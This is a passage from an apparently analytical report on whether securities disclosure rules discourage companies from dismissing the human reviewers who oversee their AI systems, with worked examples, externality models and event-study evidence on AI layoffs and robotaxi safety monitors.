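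Rule 10b-5, the anti-fraud rule, forbids false statements of material fact, and half-truths, in connection with buying or selling securities. If the insurer dismissed its experienced adjusters but still said that such adjusters review its AI system's decisions, it could face claims from the SEC and investors. Saying nothing would carry less legal risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission, even where Item 303 required the information. The SEC can still enforce Item 303. The insurer could also mislead investors by warning that errors "may" occur when serious ones have already occurred. The Ninth Circuit has held that similar warnings about other risks can be misleading.

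Existing rules therefore cover the removal of reviewers, at least where the amounts are large. The Investor Advisory Committee largely agreed. Its draft, quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, called Items 101 and 303 "flexible enough" for guidance on AI. The disagreement is about how much companies should be free to decide for themselves.

### Atkins's and Peirce's objections

Atkins (2026) argues in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* that this freedom keeps disclosure useful. He warns that if each new technology brings new disclosure requirements, the resulting "morass of information" can hide more than it reveals. He also says the SEC has already acted against people who made false or exaggerated claims about AI.

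The worry about volume is reasonable, because annual reports are long and a checklist can produce pages of standard wording. It is a weaker objection to requiring only a few figures. A company could report in one line the share of AI-made payments that take effect without a person's approval, and investors could compare that share from year to year, which they cannot do with a general warning. Atkins's approach also relies on managers to recognize material risks, and managers who have just saved $10 million have little reason to look for them.

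In the same speech, Atkins called human involvement "imperative" at every stage of the SEC's own risk assessment program, which uses AI tools. An algorithm may spot an anomaly, he said, but it does not weigh credibility or assess intent. His reason was partly legal, since the SEC owes due process to the people it investigates. An insurer has no such constitutional duty to its customers, but judging whether a claim is honest also involves credibility and intent, so an investor in an insurer could reasonably want to know whether people still make that judgment.

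Commissioner Hester Peirce (2025), in *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, asked why uneven AI disclosures are a problem, since a new company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one. Uneven disclosure does not prove that the rules have failed, but it does leave investors unable to tell a company with little to report from one that prefers to say nothing.

Peirce also warned that asking companies to disclose board oversight of AI, "if any", could push them to create "a superfluous AI oversight function". This is plausible. A company could truthfully report that it has none, but few boards would want to, and setting up a committee is cheap compared with employing 100 adjusters.

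Her objection is a good one against the board item, but it is weaker against figures on how well review works. A new committee does not raise the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Managers could still raise that share by planting errors that are easy to spot, so a rule would have to specify how to choose the errors. That would make the rule more prescriptive, which Peirce also opposes.

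This objection rests on the principle that SEC disclosure rules should be neutral about how companies run their business. The principle is hard to answer for people who want disclosure to make companies keep their reviewers, but easy for people who want accurate share prices. In the chemical company example, better information nearly halved the reward for removing reviewers without the SEC taking any view on whether the company should keep them. Managers might behave differently as a result, but only because investors had worked out what the plan was worth.

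Peirce also contends that the SEC cannot require companies to disclose immaterial information unless Congress tells it to. The securities statutes arguably give the SEC broader authority, because they refer to information that is necessary or appropriate "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC has long used fixed thresholds that have little to do with materiality. For example, companies must currently report a top executive's perks once they total $10,000, a trivial sum for most companies.

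Peirce would also let companies decide for themselves what counts as AI. She and the committee disagree here mainly about whether a company must publish its definition.

### What the SEC proposes to change

The claim that existing rules are enough depends on those rules staying in place. In 2026 the SEC proposed loosening several of them, and all of these proposals still appear to be pending as of early December.

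The most important proposed change here concerns the categories that determine how much a company must disclose. The SEC estimates that 80.8% of public companies would become "non-accelerated filers", which have lighter duties. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, points out in a comment letter that these companies could leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports. About 1,386 companies would move from full to reduced disclosure. A company would also need 60 months of reporting history before full disclosure applied, so GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with about 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held shares, would at first be a non-accelerated filer.

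An investor in one of these companies might find no risk factors, although Atkins named them as one place investors can learn about AI. The companies that kept full disclosure would still make up most of the stock market's value. Others might keep publishing warnings voluntarily, because US law gives forecasts some protection from lawsuits if they come with meaningful cautions.

Atkins also wants to narrow the risk factors that remain. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he argues that companies list almost every possible risk to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that with less pressure to do so they could focus on risks distinctive to their business. A shorter list could make an unusual reliance on unreviewed AI easier to find, or give a company an excuse not to mention it. The SEC's wider review of Regulation S-K, announced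 in January, could also change Items 101 and 303. According to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026), the review aims to prioritize material information and leave out the rest. Public comments were due by April 13.

Pay disclosure can show whether a company rewards its managers for cutting staff. In November the SEC (2026) proposed requiring companies to detail the pay of only two executives, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, instead of typically five or more. The proposal would also raise the threshold for disclosing perks to $150,000 and delete a list of 15 example topics for the discussion of pay. If the insurer's head of claims is among its top five earners and receives a bonus for lowering the cost of each claim, investors can learn of it now but probably would not under the proposal.

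Another proposal, from the SEC, would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. Investors would wait longer to see a sudden fall in the cost of handling claims, but managers might feel less pressure to produce one. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that, as of August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

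Rescinding the 2024 climate disclosure rules would change little for these investors directly, because the rules never took effect (3BL Media, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*). But it would make a similar rule for AI less likely, because the climate rules were a recent example of the SEC requiring specific information about one kind of risk. Public pension managers objected to rescinding the rules because they would provide information that investors cannot always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

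The SEC's September 16 proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 is the one that most affects investors' ability to ask questions. The rule lets eligible shareholders put a proposal in the materials a company sends out before its annual meeting, so that all shareholders can vote on it. A pension fund could use it to request a report on how an insurer reviews its AI system's decisions. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, said that Congress never gave the SEC authority over which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that the states should decide.

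No state currently requires companies to publish such proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Unless a state or the insurer's governing documents required the insurer to include the pension fund's request, the fund would have to persuade management to include it or pay to contact other shareholders itself. A companion proposal would end the public notices that large shareholders file when they urge others to vote a certain way, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). SEC staff had already announced in August that they would withdraw from their traditional role in the Rule 14a-8 process. Lawsuits could still pause the rescission, according to experts cited in Webb and Gambetta's *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (2026).

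## The view that disclosure cannot protect people outside the company

Some critics of disclosure accept that better information would reduce the reward for removing oversight, but object that even well-informed investors count only the losses that reach the company. A plan can therefore benefit shareholders even if it harms society as a whole.

### Losses that shareholders do not bear

The chemical company in the earlier example saves $5 million a year by dismissing the reviewers who check its AI system's commands, but the yearly chance of a $300 million accident rises from 1% to 3%. The added risk costs an average of $6 million a year, and the company bears 40% of that.

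| | Company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $5m | none | $5m |
| Added expected loss | $2.4m | $3.6m | $6m |
| Net result | gains $2.6m | lose $3.6m | loses $1m |

Society loses $1 million a year, but informed investors value the company at $52 million more. Better information cannot remove that reward, because $52 million is the correct price for what shareholders receive.

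The company's gain would disappear only if it bore about 83% of the loss ($5 million ÷ $6 million), or $250 million of a $300 million accident. Dismissing the reviewers leaves society better off if the yearly chance of an accident without them is below about 2.7%, and shareholders better off if it is below about 5.2%. Between those two figures, dismissing them is profitable for the company but costs society more than it saves.

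Large funds own shares in thousands of companies, so they may bear some of the harm, for instance if the accident closes a factory they partly own. But they don't bear a neighbor's injuries. The chemical company's management also has little reason to consider damage to other firms, just as each owner in Pinter's model treats the risk of a common loss as something it cannot change.

### Harm too small to be material

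The materiality test widens this gap because it counts harm to other people mainly when that harm affects the company's prospects, and a large company can bear large losses without much effect on its prospects.

Suppose the chemical company makes a profit of $4 billion a year. An accident would cost it $120 million, or 3% of one year's profit, and the added risk would cost it an average of 0.06% of that profit. Its lawyers could reasonably decide that investors don't need to know. If a company with the same plants, and so the same danger to neighbors, made only $40 million a year, an accident would cost it three years' profit, and it would very likely have to warn investors.

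Georgiev (2017), in *Too Big to Disclose*, calls such omissions "materiality blindspots" and gives examples from other kinds of disclosure. When Microsoft agreed to buy Skype for $8.5 billion in 2011, its largest deal until then, it did not report the key terms of the agreement or file the text with the SEC. Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, railroads and utilities, disclosed no individual lawsuit in five years. Georgiev presumes that both companies judged these matters immaterial, which the law allowed.

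Georgiev proposes adding fixed dollar thresholds to the materiality test in certain areas. A threshold of $50 million would make the $120 million accident material however large the company was. It would not help customers when the company gains what they lose. If an insurer's unreviewed AI system wrongly refuses 5,000 claims of $4,000 each, the customers lose $20 million and the insurer keeps it. A threshold would cover this only if it counted other people's losses.

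### DuPont's decision in 1984

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses thousands of internal documents to reconstruct a decision of this kind. DuPont made Teflon with a toxic chemical called PFOA, and in 1984 it learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. Its executives could stop using the chemical, install an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total cost worth $18.8 million in 1984. Shapira and Zingales put the health costs of carrying on at $369 million, a deliberately low estimate that covers six diseases among 70,000 people. DuPont kept using the chemical and doubled production.

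This may well have been the best decision for shareholders. DuPont insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they expected a large bill if the facts came out. The bill exceeded $1 billion, but the largest payment came in 2017, 33 years after the decision. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, the legal costs were worth only about $100 million when the executives met. Saving $18.8 million was worthwhile if the executives put the chance of detection and punishment below 19%. Shapira and Zingales think the executives probably did, because the neighbors won only through a series of unlikely events. For example, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the neighbors' case, and West Virginia's highest court had just recognized the kind of claim they needed.

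One case cannot show how often companies do this. The documents also show uncertainty about how harmful PFOA was, and no clear decision to hurt anyone. Many experts expect such cases to be rare. In a 2022 survey that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% of leading financial economists said profit maximization does not create significant negative externalities, and 30% said it does.

Shapira and Zingales argue that the threat of reputational damage deters companies from causing harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. By that standard, a chemical explosion is much more likely to damage a company's reputation than an insurer's AI system wrongly refusing the claims of thousands of customers who never find out.

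### Why firms automate too much even when they see the consequences

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that information is enough. In its model, workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, so every firm in the industry loses sales. Firms can go on passing this cost to others even when everyone can see it. The model supports the case against disclosure only by analogy, because it includes no accidents or reviewers.

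Each firm replaces workers with AI until:

*saving per job − the firm's own share of the lost sales = cost of fitting AI into one more job*

In symbols, this is *s − ℓ/N = kα*, where *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* is the sales the whole industry loses per job, *N* is the number of firms, *α* is the share of jobs automated, and *k* sets how quickly the remaining jobs become harder to automate.

In an example that uses proportions from one of the paper's illustrations, seven firms each have 1,000 workers. A worker costs $100,000 a year and AI does the same job for $30,000, so automating a job saves $70,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through new work or benefits and loses the other $70,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated job costs the industry $35,000 in sales. The firm that automates the job loses only a seventh of that,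 or $5,000. If *k* is $100,000, the firm stops automating at 65% of jobs, where $70,000 − $5,000 = $100,000 × *α*. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000 and stop at 35%.

| | Each firm decides alone | All seven decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Rise in each firm's profit | $1.6m | $6.1m |
| Workers' income, per firm (previously $100m) | $54.5m | $75.5m |

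Both owners and workers do worse when the firms decide separately. But a firm that stopped automating at 35% while its six rivals went to 65% would end up $2.9 million worse off than before anyone automated. It would lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and give up much of the savings from automation. Warning the firms about the outcome doesn't help, because each already knows it and still does best by automating more.

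The result holds only if nothing else replaces the lost spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that if interest rates could fall freely, firm owners' extra savings would pay for investment and spending elsewhere, and there would be no case for a corrective tax. They also say that job losses are not yet large enough for the effect to be visible.

The analogy is also imperfect because different people bear the losses. An investor who owned all seven firms would want them to stop at 35%, because the sales one firm destroys belong to the others. But an investor who owned every chemical company would still profit from dismissing the reviewers, because most of the loss from an accident falls on people rather than on other chemical companies. Shareholders are therefore even less likely to solve the accident problem than the problem in the model.

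### Liability, required oversight, insurance and taxes

People who hold this view would rather change what the company has to pay, or what it may do, than what its investors know.

The main remedy Catalini and colleagues propose is liability that covers rare but very large losses. If the chemical company had to pay for the whole accident, dismissing its reviewers would cost it $1 million a year on average, so it would keep them.

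Delaying payment can undo much of this. If the company paid the full $300 million ten years after the accident, without interest, and discounted future costs at 8% a year, the payment would be worth about 46% of that sum at the time of the accident, little more than the 40% the company already bears. Shapira and Zingales propose changing the rules on interest for the period before a judgment, which would reduce the benefit of stalling.

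Liability also requires someone to trace the harm to the company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about AI agents, whose actions can affect many people who never agreed to them. Without a record linking an agent's decisions to its actions, a court cannot apportion the harm.

A company may also be unable to pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), suggests collecting the money beforehand. A developer would put capital into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account and lose that capital if it deployed its system without independent safety certification. The larger the sum, the more valuable the system would have to be for deploying it without certification to make sense.

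Insurance turns a rare loss into a yearly bill that managers can't overlook. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurers could in effect regulate developers of the most advanced AI, mainly through policies that cover harm to third parties. But an insurer considers only the claims it may have to pay. The chemical company's fair premium increase would be about $2.4 million a year, because the policy would cover only losses for which the company is liable. Premiums therefore don't reflect harm beyond a company's liability, so the paper treats the choice of liability rules as central.

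Lawmakers can also require oversight directly, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Such a rule applies before anyone is hurt, and nobody has to prove who caused an injury. But it applies even where oversight costs more than the harm it prevents. If dismissing the reviewers raised the chance of an accident by only one percentage point, for example, keeping them would cost $5 million a year and prevent $3 million of expected harm. Requiring a company to employ reviewers also does not ensure that they pay attention.

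Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it imposes on other firms. In the seven-firm example, the tax would be $30,000 per job and would cut each firm's automation from 65% to 35%. A tax on profits would not change the firm's decision, since it takes the same fraction of the profit whatever the firm chooses.

A tax on automated jobs would target missing oversight poorly. An insurer would pay it for closing its call center, even if it kept every adjuster, but not for giving each adjuster six times as many claims. It would be better to charge the chemical company $3.6 million a year for running its plants without reviewers, since that is the average loss it imposes on others, but somebody would have to estimate that figure. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) see a role for taxes in correcting harm, compensating those who bear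 it and paying for regulators, but the difficulties they list include measurement, leakage and the burden on innovation. They conclude that a tax has to fit the particular harm.

### What people outside the company can do with disclosures

Defenders of disclosure reply that people other than investors read it too. Georgiev (2026), in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, argues that disclosure rules can also be designed to change how companies behave or to inform the public, and that such rules may still be useful to investors.

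Customers could leave an insurer that lets AI refuse claims without human review. Workers at a chemical plant could bargain to bring the reviewers back. A liability insurer could raise the company's premium, a court could treat the report as evidence of what managers knew, and a safety regulator could use it to decide which plant to inspect. These responses could make the company bear more of the cost of its decision, although in the example its share would have to rise from 40% to 83%. Some victims also have few options, such as people who live beside a chemical plant and can't switch to another one.

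The DuPont case supports this reply more than it might seem to. Polluting was profitable only because detection was unlikely. If DuPont had been required to publish its water tests in 1984, it would have had to expect lawsuits, probably much sooner, and an $18.8 million incinerator would have looked cheap compared with a $100 million legal bill. Shapira and Zingales themselves favor remedies that reveal information, such as an environmental "qui tam" law, which would let private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. They warn that higher penalties alone may give companies more reason to hide what they know.

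But a general warning to shareholders would have been little use to the neighbors, who needed test results for their own water. A duty to report what a company knows can also discourage it from finding out. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company that has to publish its AI system's near misses could likewise stop recording them, so a rule would have to require companies to record near misses as well as report them.

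Most of the alternatives need this information too. Courts need records of what an AI agent did, and insurers need failure rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their tax depends on knowing how much each firm has automated, and they suggest mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits. A company could give such figures to an authority in confidence.

The disclosure system also leaves out large private companies, which Georgiev notes have multiplied. If one of them owned the chemical plants, it could dismiss the reviewers without filing anything with the SEC, but a law on liability or oversight could still apply to it.

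## Share prices after companies replace workers with AI

Supporters and opponents of new disclosure rules disagree about how investors react when a company automates its work. Share prices around layoff announcements offer some evidence, because the announcements have known dates and prices respond quickly. The evidence is indirect, since a layoff may remove many of the people who oversee an AI system or none of them.

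### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without it. *Investor Reaction to Financial Disclosures Across Topics* (2018) describes the method and applies it to 8-K filings. Researchers estimate the expected, or "normal", return and subtract it from the observed return to get the abnormal return. If the hypothetical insurer's shares rise 3% on the day it announces layoffs, and would normally have risen 1% given how the wider market moved that day, the abnormal return is 2%.

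A company's shares move for many reasons, so one company's result means little. Researchers therefore average over many announcements and measure returns over a short window, often from the day before to the day after. The average can still be imprecise. If abnormal returns over three days typically vary by 5 percentage points from one company to the next, an average over 100 announcements has a margin of error of about 1 point either way.

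### The average reaction to AI layoffs

Real companies that announce AI layoffs gain much less value on average than the 12.5% that the insurer in the first example gained by dismissing its reviewers. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes University of Pittsburgh research on hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average return around the layoff announcements was close to zero, and the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases.

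Ma's article does not give the number of layoff announcements, the length of the window or the margin of error, so it is unclear how small a reward the study could have detected. A 1% gain would be hard to tell from zero with 100 announcements, yet it is worth $100 million to the shareholders of a $10 billion company. An average near zero can also result from large gains and losses that cancel out, for example if investors believe half of the companies' plans and distrust the rest.

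Ma attributes the weak reaction to hidden costs, above all to employees who fear for their jobs and resist the technology. The researchers examined millions of employees' reviews of their employers on the website Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and became sharply more negative after AI layoffs. Employees' views of AI were strongly associated with productivity, while managers' optimism in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts was not. The team's wider project covers more than 3,200 companies, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

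If Ma is right, investors look beyond the wage savings, which supports the view that markets can discipline careless automation. But low morale soon affects a company's own results. Investors could account for that effect correctly and still overlook the risk of a rare accident, or ignore the risk of one that mostly hurts other people. The association with productivity could also arise because employees of struggling companies are gloomier about everything, including AI.

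### Layoffs as bad news about the company

The investment bank Goldman Sachs found a more negative reaction than Ma did. According to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*, shares fell by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring, and by more when companies cited restructuring. The companies making cuts had slower profit growth than others in their industries, and their capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster.

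Share price moves after layoffs are hard to interpret because investors use layoffs to judge a company's finances as well as its future wage bill. If the expected savings add 4% to a company's value and signs of weak sales subtract 6%, the shares fall by 2% even though investors rewarded the savings. A fall therefore does not prove that investors dislike automation.

Companies also choose which reasons to give for layoffs. A University of Sydney (2026) commentary reports the view that some companies overhired during the pandemic and now cite AI as a more palatable reason for cutting staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar accusation. Counts of AI layoffs depend on these stated reasons. According to CFO Dive, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced US job cuts, had attributed 91,753 cuts since 2023 to AI by early 2026, about 3% of the total. *AI Layoffs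 Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the firm then counted more than 87,000 in roughly the first five months of 2026. Some of that increase may come from companies that would have made the same cuts anyway and cited AI because it was a more acceptable explanation.

### CNBC's list of 23 companies

In May 2026 the business news channel CNBC compiled a list of 23 S&P 500 companies across multiple sectors that had made layoffs linked to AI, according to a post quoted by PulseAugur. Briefs.co reports that 13 of them were trading lower on May 15 than on the day they announced the cuts. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average.

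That average is easy to misread because it leaves out the ten companies whose shares didn't fall. If those shares were unchanged, the average across all 23 companies was a fall of about 14%. If they gained about 33% on average, the overall average was zero. The count of 13 is also unremarkable, since 13 or more of 23 shares would fall about one time in three if each had an even chance of falling.

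It is also not entirely clear which companies the list includes. One of Briefs.co's examples is Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers whose shares fell 54% after it laid off 30% of its staff. Fiverr is not in the S&P 500, so either the list was broader than described or Fiverr was an additional example.

A larger problem is that these figures are not abnormal returns. Salesforce's shares had fallen about 32% since it cut 4,000 jobs in September 2025, and Nike's about 35% since it cut nearly 800 jobs at its distribution centers in January. Over four to eight months, many other things can affect a company's share price. For example, AI may threaten what the company sells. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory event study, examined share prices from the day before to the day after news about AI agents on February 24, 2026. The sharpest falls were among companies whose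 revenue the technology threatened most directly. A software company could lose value for that reason soon after a layoff, and observers could mistake the layoff for the cause.

CNBC's comparison may also miss the immediate reaction. If it starts from the closing price on the day of the announcement, it leaves out any jump or fall that day, which is what an event study is meant to measure.

### Block's jump

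The payments company Block is the best-known case of investors rewarding AI layoffs. On February 26, 2026, it said it would shrink from just over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Its shares rose 24% that day, according to a blog post by the business software company ManageEngine (2026), though this figure appears to come from after-hours trading. By the end of the next day, the gain was about 17%.

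Wage savings alone could account for a rise of this size, even if investors expected no other benefit from AI. If each of the 4,000 jobs cost Block $200,000 a year, cutting them would save $800 million before tax and $600 million after tax at 25%. At 12 times earnings, that saving is worth $7.2 billion, more than a fifth of Block's value before the announcement, which was a little over $30 billion. The true cost per job may be quite different, and the estimate also assumes that the savings last and that Block loses nothing by having fewer people.

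Block announced the layoffs alongside its quarterly results and its forecast for 2026, so an event study cannot tell how much of the jump in its share price came from the layoffs. Block's circumstances were also unusual. ManageEngine points out that Block described itself as profitable and growing, as did the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose shares also rose when it cut 700 jobs some weeks later. A layoff at a growing company is less likely to make investors worry about weak sales, which may be why Block's shares rose so much more than the average in Ma's study.

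Investors could estimate the savings from the number of job cuts, but not how much oversight Block had lost.

### Layoffs that companies later reverse

A share price gain like Block's is justified only if the savings last. ETtoday's *AI裁員換獲利 美研究揭代價* (2026) reports that the recruitment firm Robert Half found about 29% of companies that had cut jobs because of AI later reopened them, usually at pay 20 to 35% higher. Hiring and training skilled replacements can cost one and a half to two times the wages the company saved.

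*Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Forrester's finding that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of these layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at much lower pay. This forecast conflicts with Robert Half's finding on pay. The two may be describing different jobs, since companies have to pay more for scarce skills but can hire call center staff in cheaper countries.

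The insurer's value rose by $90 million because investors expected it to save $10 million a year indefinitely. If it rehires all 100 reviewers after two years at 25% higher pay, its annual wage bill will be $2.5 million higher than before the layoffs. Leaving aside hiring costs and interest, the two years of savings are worth $15 million after tax, but the higher wages reduce the company's value by $22.5 million, leaving shareholders $7.5 million worse off than if it had kept the reviewers.

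Investors may not notice for some time when a company refills jobs it had given to AI. Companies announce layoffs on a particular day but can rehire one person at a time, which leaves no single date on which to measure the market's reaction. Rehiring also doesn't necessarily restore oversight. For example, an insurer may rehire its call center staff but not the adjusters who approved payments.

### Gains that come before the announcement

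An average reaction near zero could also mean that share prices already reflected the expected savings. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, sorted companies by how closely their share prices moved with growth in the use of AI. In the five days around the release of a new model by a leading AI developer, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known patterns in share returns. They also cite earlier research which found that companies whose work was most exposed to generative AI gained about 5% relative to the least exposed when ChatGPT launched in 2022, before many companies had announced AI layoffs.

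Suppose dismissing its reviewers would raise an insurer's share price from $24 to $27, and investors think there is an 80% chance that it will do so. They would already pay $26.40 a share. When the insurer announces the dismissals, the price rises by only 60 cents, or 2.3%, although the full reward is $3, or 12.5%. As AI layoffs become more common, investors will expect more of them, and event studies will understate the reward by a wider margin.

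AI can also make employees more productive, so these gains are not simply a reward for cutting jobs. Borri and colleagues found that share prices implied more benefit for occupations that involve a lot of communication and persuasion than for those that involve a lot of analysis. Existing measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations, so investors were not just buying shares in companies whose jobs looked easiest to automate.

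The exposed companies also built up much of their advantage slowly. Even outside weeks when leading developers released models, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by about 0.34% a week. A three-day window around a layoff would miss most of such a gradual change.

### Tesla's safety monitors and the Cruise accident

Self-driving taxis are a closer test, because their operators say when they remove the safety monitor from the car, and a regulator can require them to put one back. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began giving some rides without an employee in the car.

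Unlike companies that replaced workers with AI, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, withdrew its driverless cars after a crash in October 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars but still allowed it to test with a safety driver. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later.

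| Date | News about oversight | Share price that day | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | First trading day after Tesla's launch with monitors | Tesla up about 8% | The launch itself, which investors had awaited for years |
| December 15, 2025 | Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had confirmed tests with nobody in the car | Tesla up about 4% | General optimism about Tesla's robotaxis |
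| January 22, 2026 | First rides without a monitor | Tesla up about 4% | Musk's promises about robots at the Davos conference; a rising market |
| October 24, 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | GM down about 2% | GM's quarterly results; a withdrawn profit forecast; a strike that spread to a highly profitable plant |
| November 29, 2023 | GM plans to cut spending on Cruise, whose driverless service is already suspended | GM up about 9% | A $10 billion share buyback, a higher dividend and a new profit forecast |

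Tesla's shares rose when it removed the monitors, but less than when it launched the service with monitors on board. Wage savings cannot explain either rise. Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion in January 2026, so a 4% rise added more than $50 billion, while a few hundred monitors would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Investors more likely saw the removal as evidence that the technology worked and that Tesla could eventually run a very large fleet. However, Tesla's shares often move by 3% or more in a day for no clear reason. Musk had also been promising for months to remove the monitors, so part of the reaction may have come earlier.

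A share price reaction is harder to interpret when a company removes human oversight of AI than when it lays off workers. The company may be telling investors that its system has become reliable enough to do without oversight. The share price that day is the same whether this is true and investors are rewarding better technology, or false and they are rewarding the company for taking a risk.

The GM figures are even harder to interpret. The strike and the withdrawn forecast could explain the whole 2% fall on October 24, and the buyback and dividend could explain most of the rise in November. Cruise was also losing more than $700 million a quarter, so some shareholders may have welcomed a smaller Cruise regardless of safety. Still, the accident showed how much a failure can cost the company itself. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise by December 2024, when it said it would stop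 funding the robotaxi business.

### Rewards that managers only believe in

Managers may remove oversight to please investors even if investors would not reward them for it. Ma writes that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise the company's value, although neither does so consistently. A 24% jump in one well-known company's share price may well influence them more than the average change across hundreds of announcements.

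They may also overestimate what AI has done for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a study based on evidence from corporate executives, found that they perceived larger productivity gains than were measured. The study suggests that revenue may take time to catch up, in which case the executives could prove right. Ma, however, cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which about 90% of executives said that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Some managers are cutting jobs because they expect gains that have not appeared in the accounts.

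If the reward is mainly something managers imagine, telling investors more about AI risks would not change what managers believe. Better evidence about how share prices respond might do more. But managers also have earnings targets, and a job cut can help them meet the next one even if it doesn't raise the share price when it is announced.

### A study that would separate jobs from oversight

A better study would start from changes in oversight instead of layoffs. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, made a similar distinction with patents. They used language models to sort US inventions in AI from 2007 to 2023, and found that those related to perception displaced workers, while those related to engagement, learning or creativity made workers more useful. Researchers could sort companies' decisions by whether people still approve, monitor or audit what the AI system does.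 For insurers, the comparison would look like this:

| | Oversight kept | Oversight reduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs cut** | Closes the call center but keeps every adjuster | Dismisses the adjusters who approve payments |
| **No jobs cut** | Adds an AI system and keeps the same checks | Gives each adjuster six times as many claims |

The reward for reducing oversight is the difference between the two columns in the same row, measured among companies that expect similar savings. Researchers would have to exclude announcements made on the same day as quarterly results, and use analysts' earlier forecasts to estimate what investors already expected. They would also need independent evidence of each AI system's error rate, to separate companies whose systems were reliable enough to justify less oversight from those whose systems were not.

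The study would need about 390 companies in each group to reliably detect a difference of 1 percentage point in three-day abnormal returns, if those returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Companies rarely announce the change in the bottom right corner of the table, so researchers would also need internal records such as review quotas and approval logs. An insurance regulator could collect these in confidence.

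With those records, researchers could measure the share price when the savings appear in the accounts and again when investors learn that oversight has been removed. If the price rises and then falls, investors rewarded the company without knowing about the risk, and earlier disclosure would have reduced the reward. If investors discount the savings from the start, they are already allowing for the risk, and new disclosure rules would add little. If the price rises and stays up even where the expected harm exceeds the savings, most of the harm probably falls on people outside the company, and disclosure to investors will not protect them.

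## Earnings targets and spending on safety

Most large US companies report their earnings every quarter, and analysts at banks and brokerage firms forecast them beforehand. A company's share price can drop sharply if its earnings fall short of the forecast. eBay's fell 22% when it missed the average forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). For the insurer in the first example, which has 30 million shares, one cent a share is $300,000 after tax. That is $400,000 before tax, the cost of 16 of its reviewers for a quarter.

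A manager who is one cent short of an earnings target therefore has a reason to drop some checks, even if investors would not reward the company for announcing that it had done so. Much of the evidence on how companies respond to this pressure concerns workplace injuries. Like human oversight of AI, workplace safety costs money now to prevent losses that might never happen.

### Cutting corners when investors are not fooled

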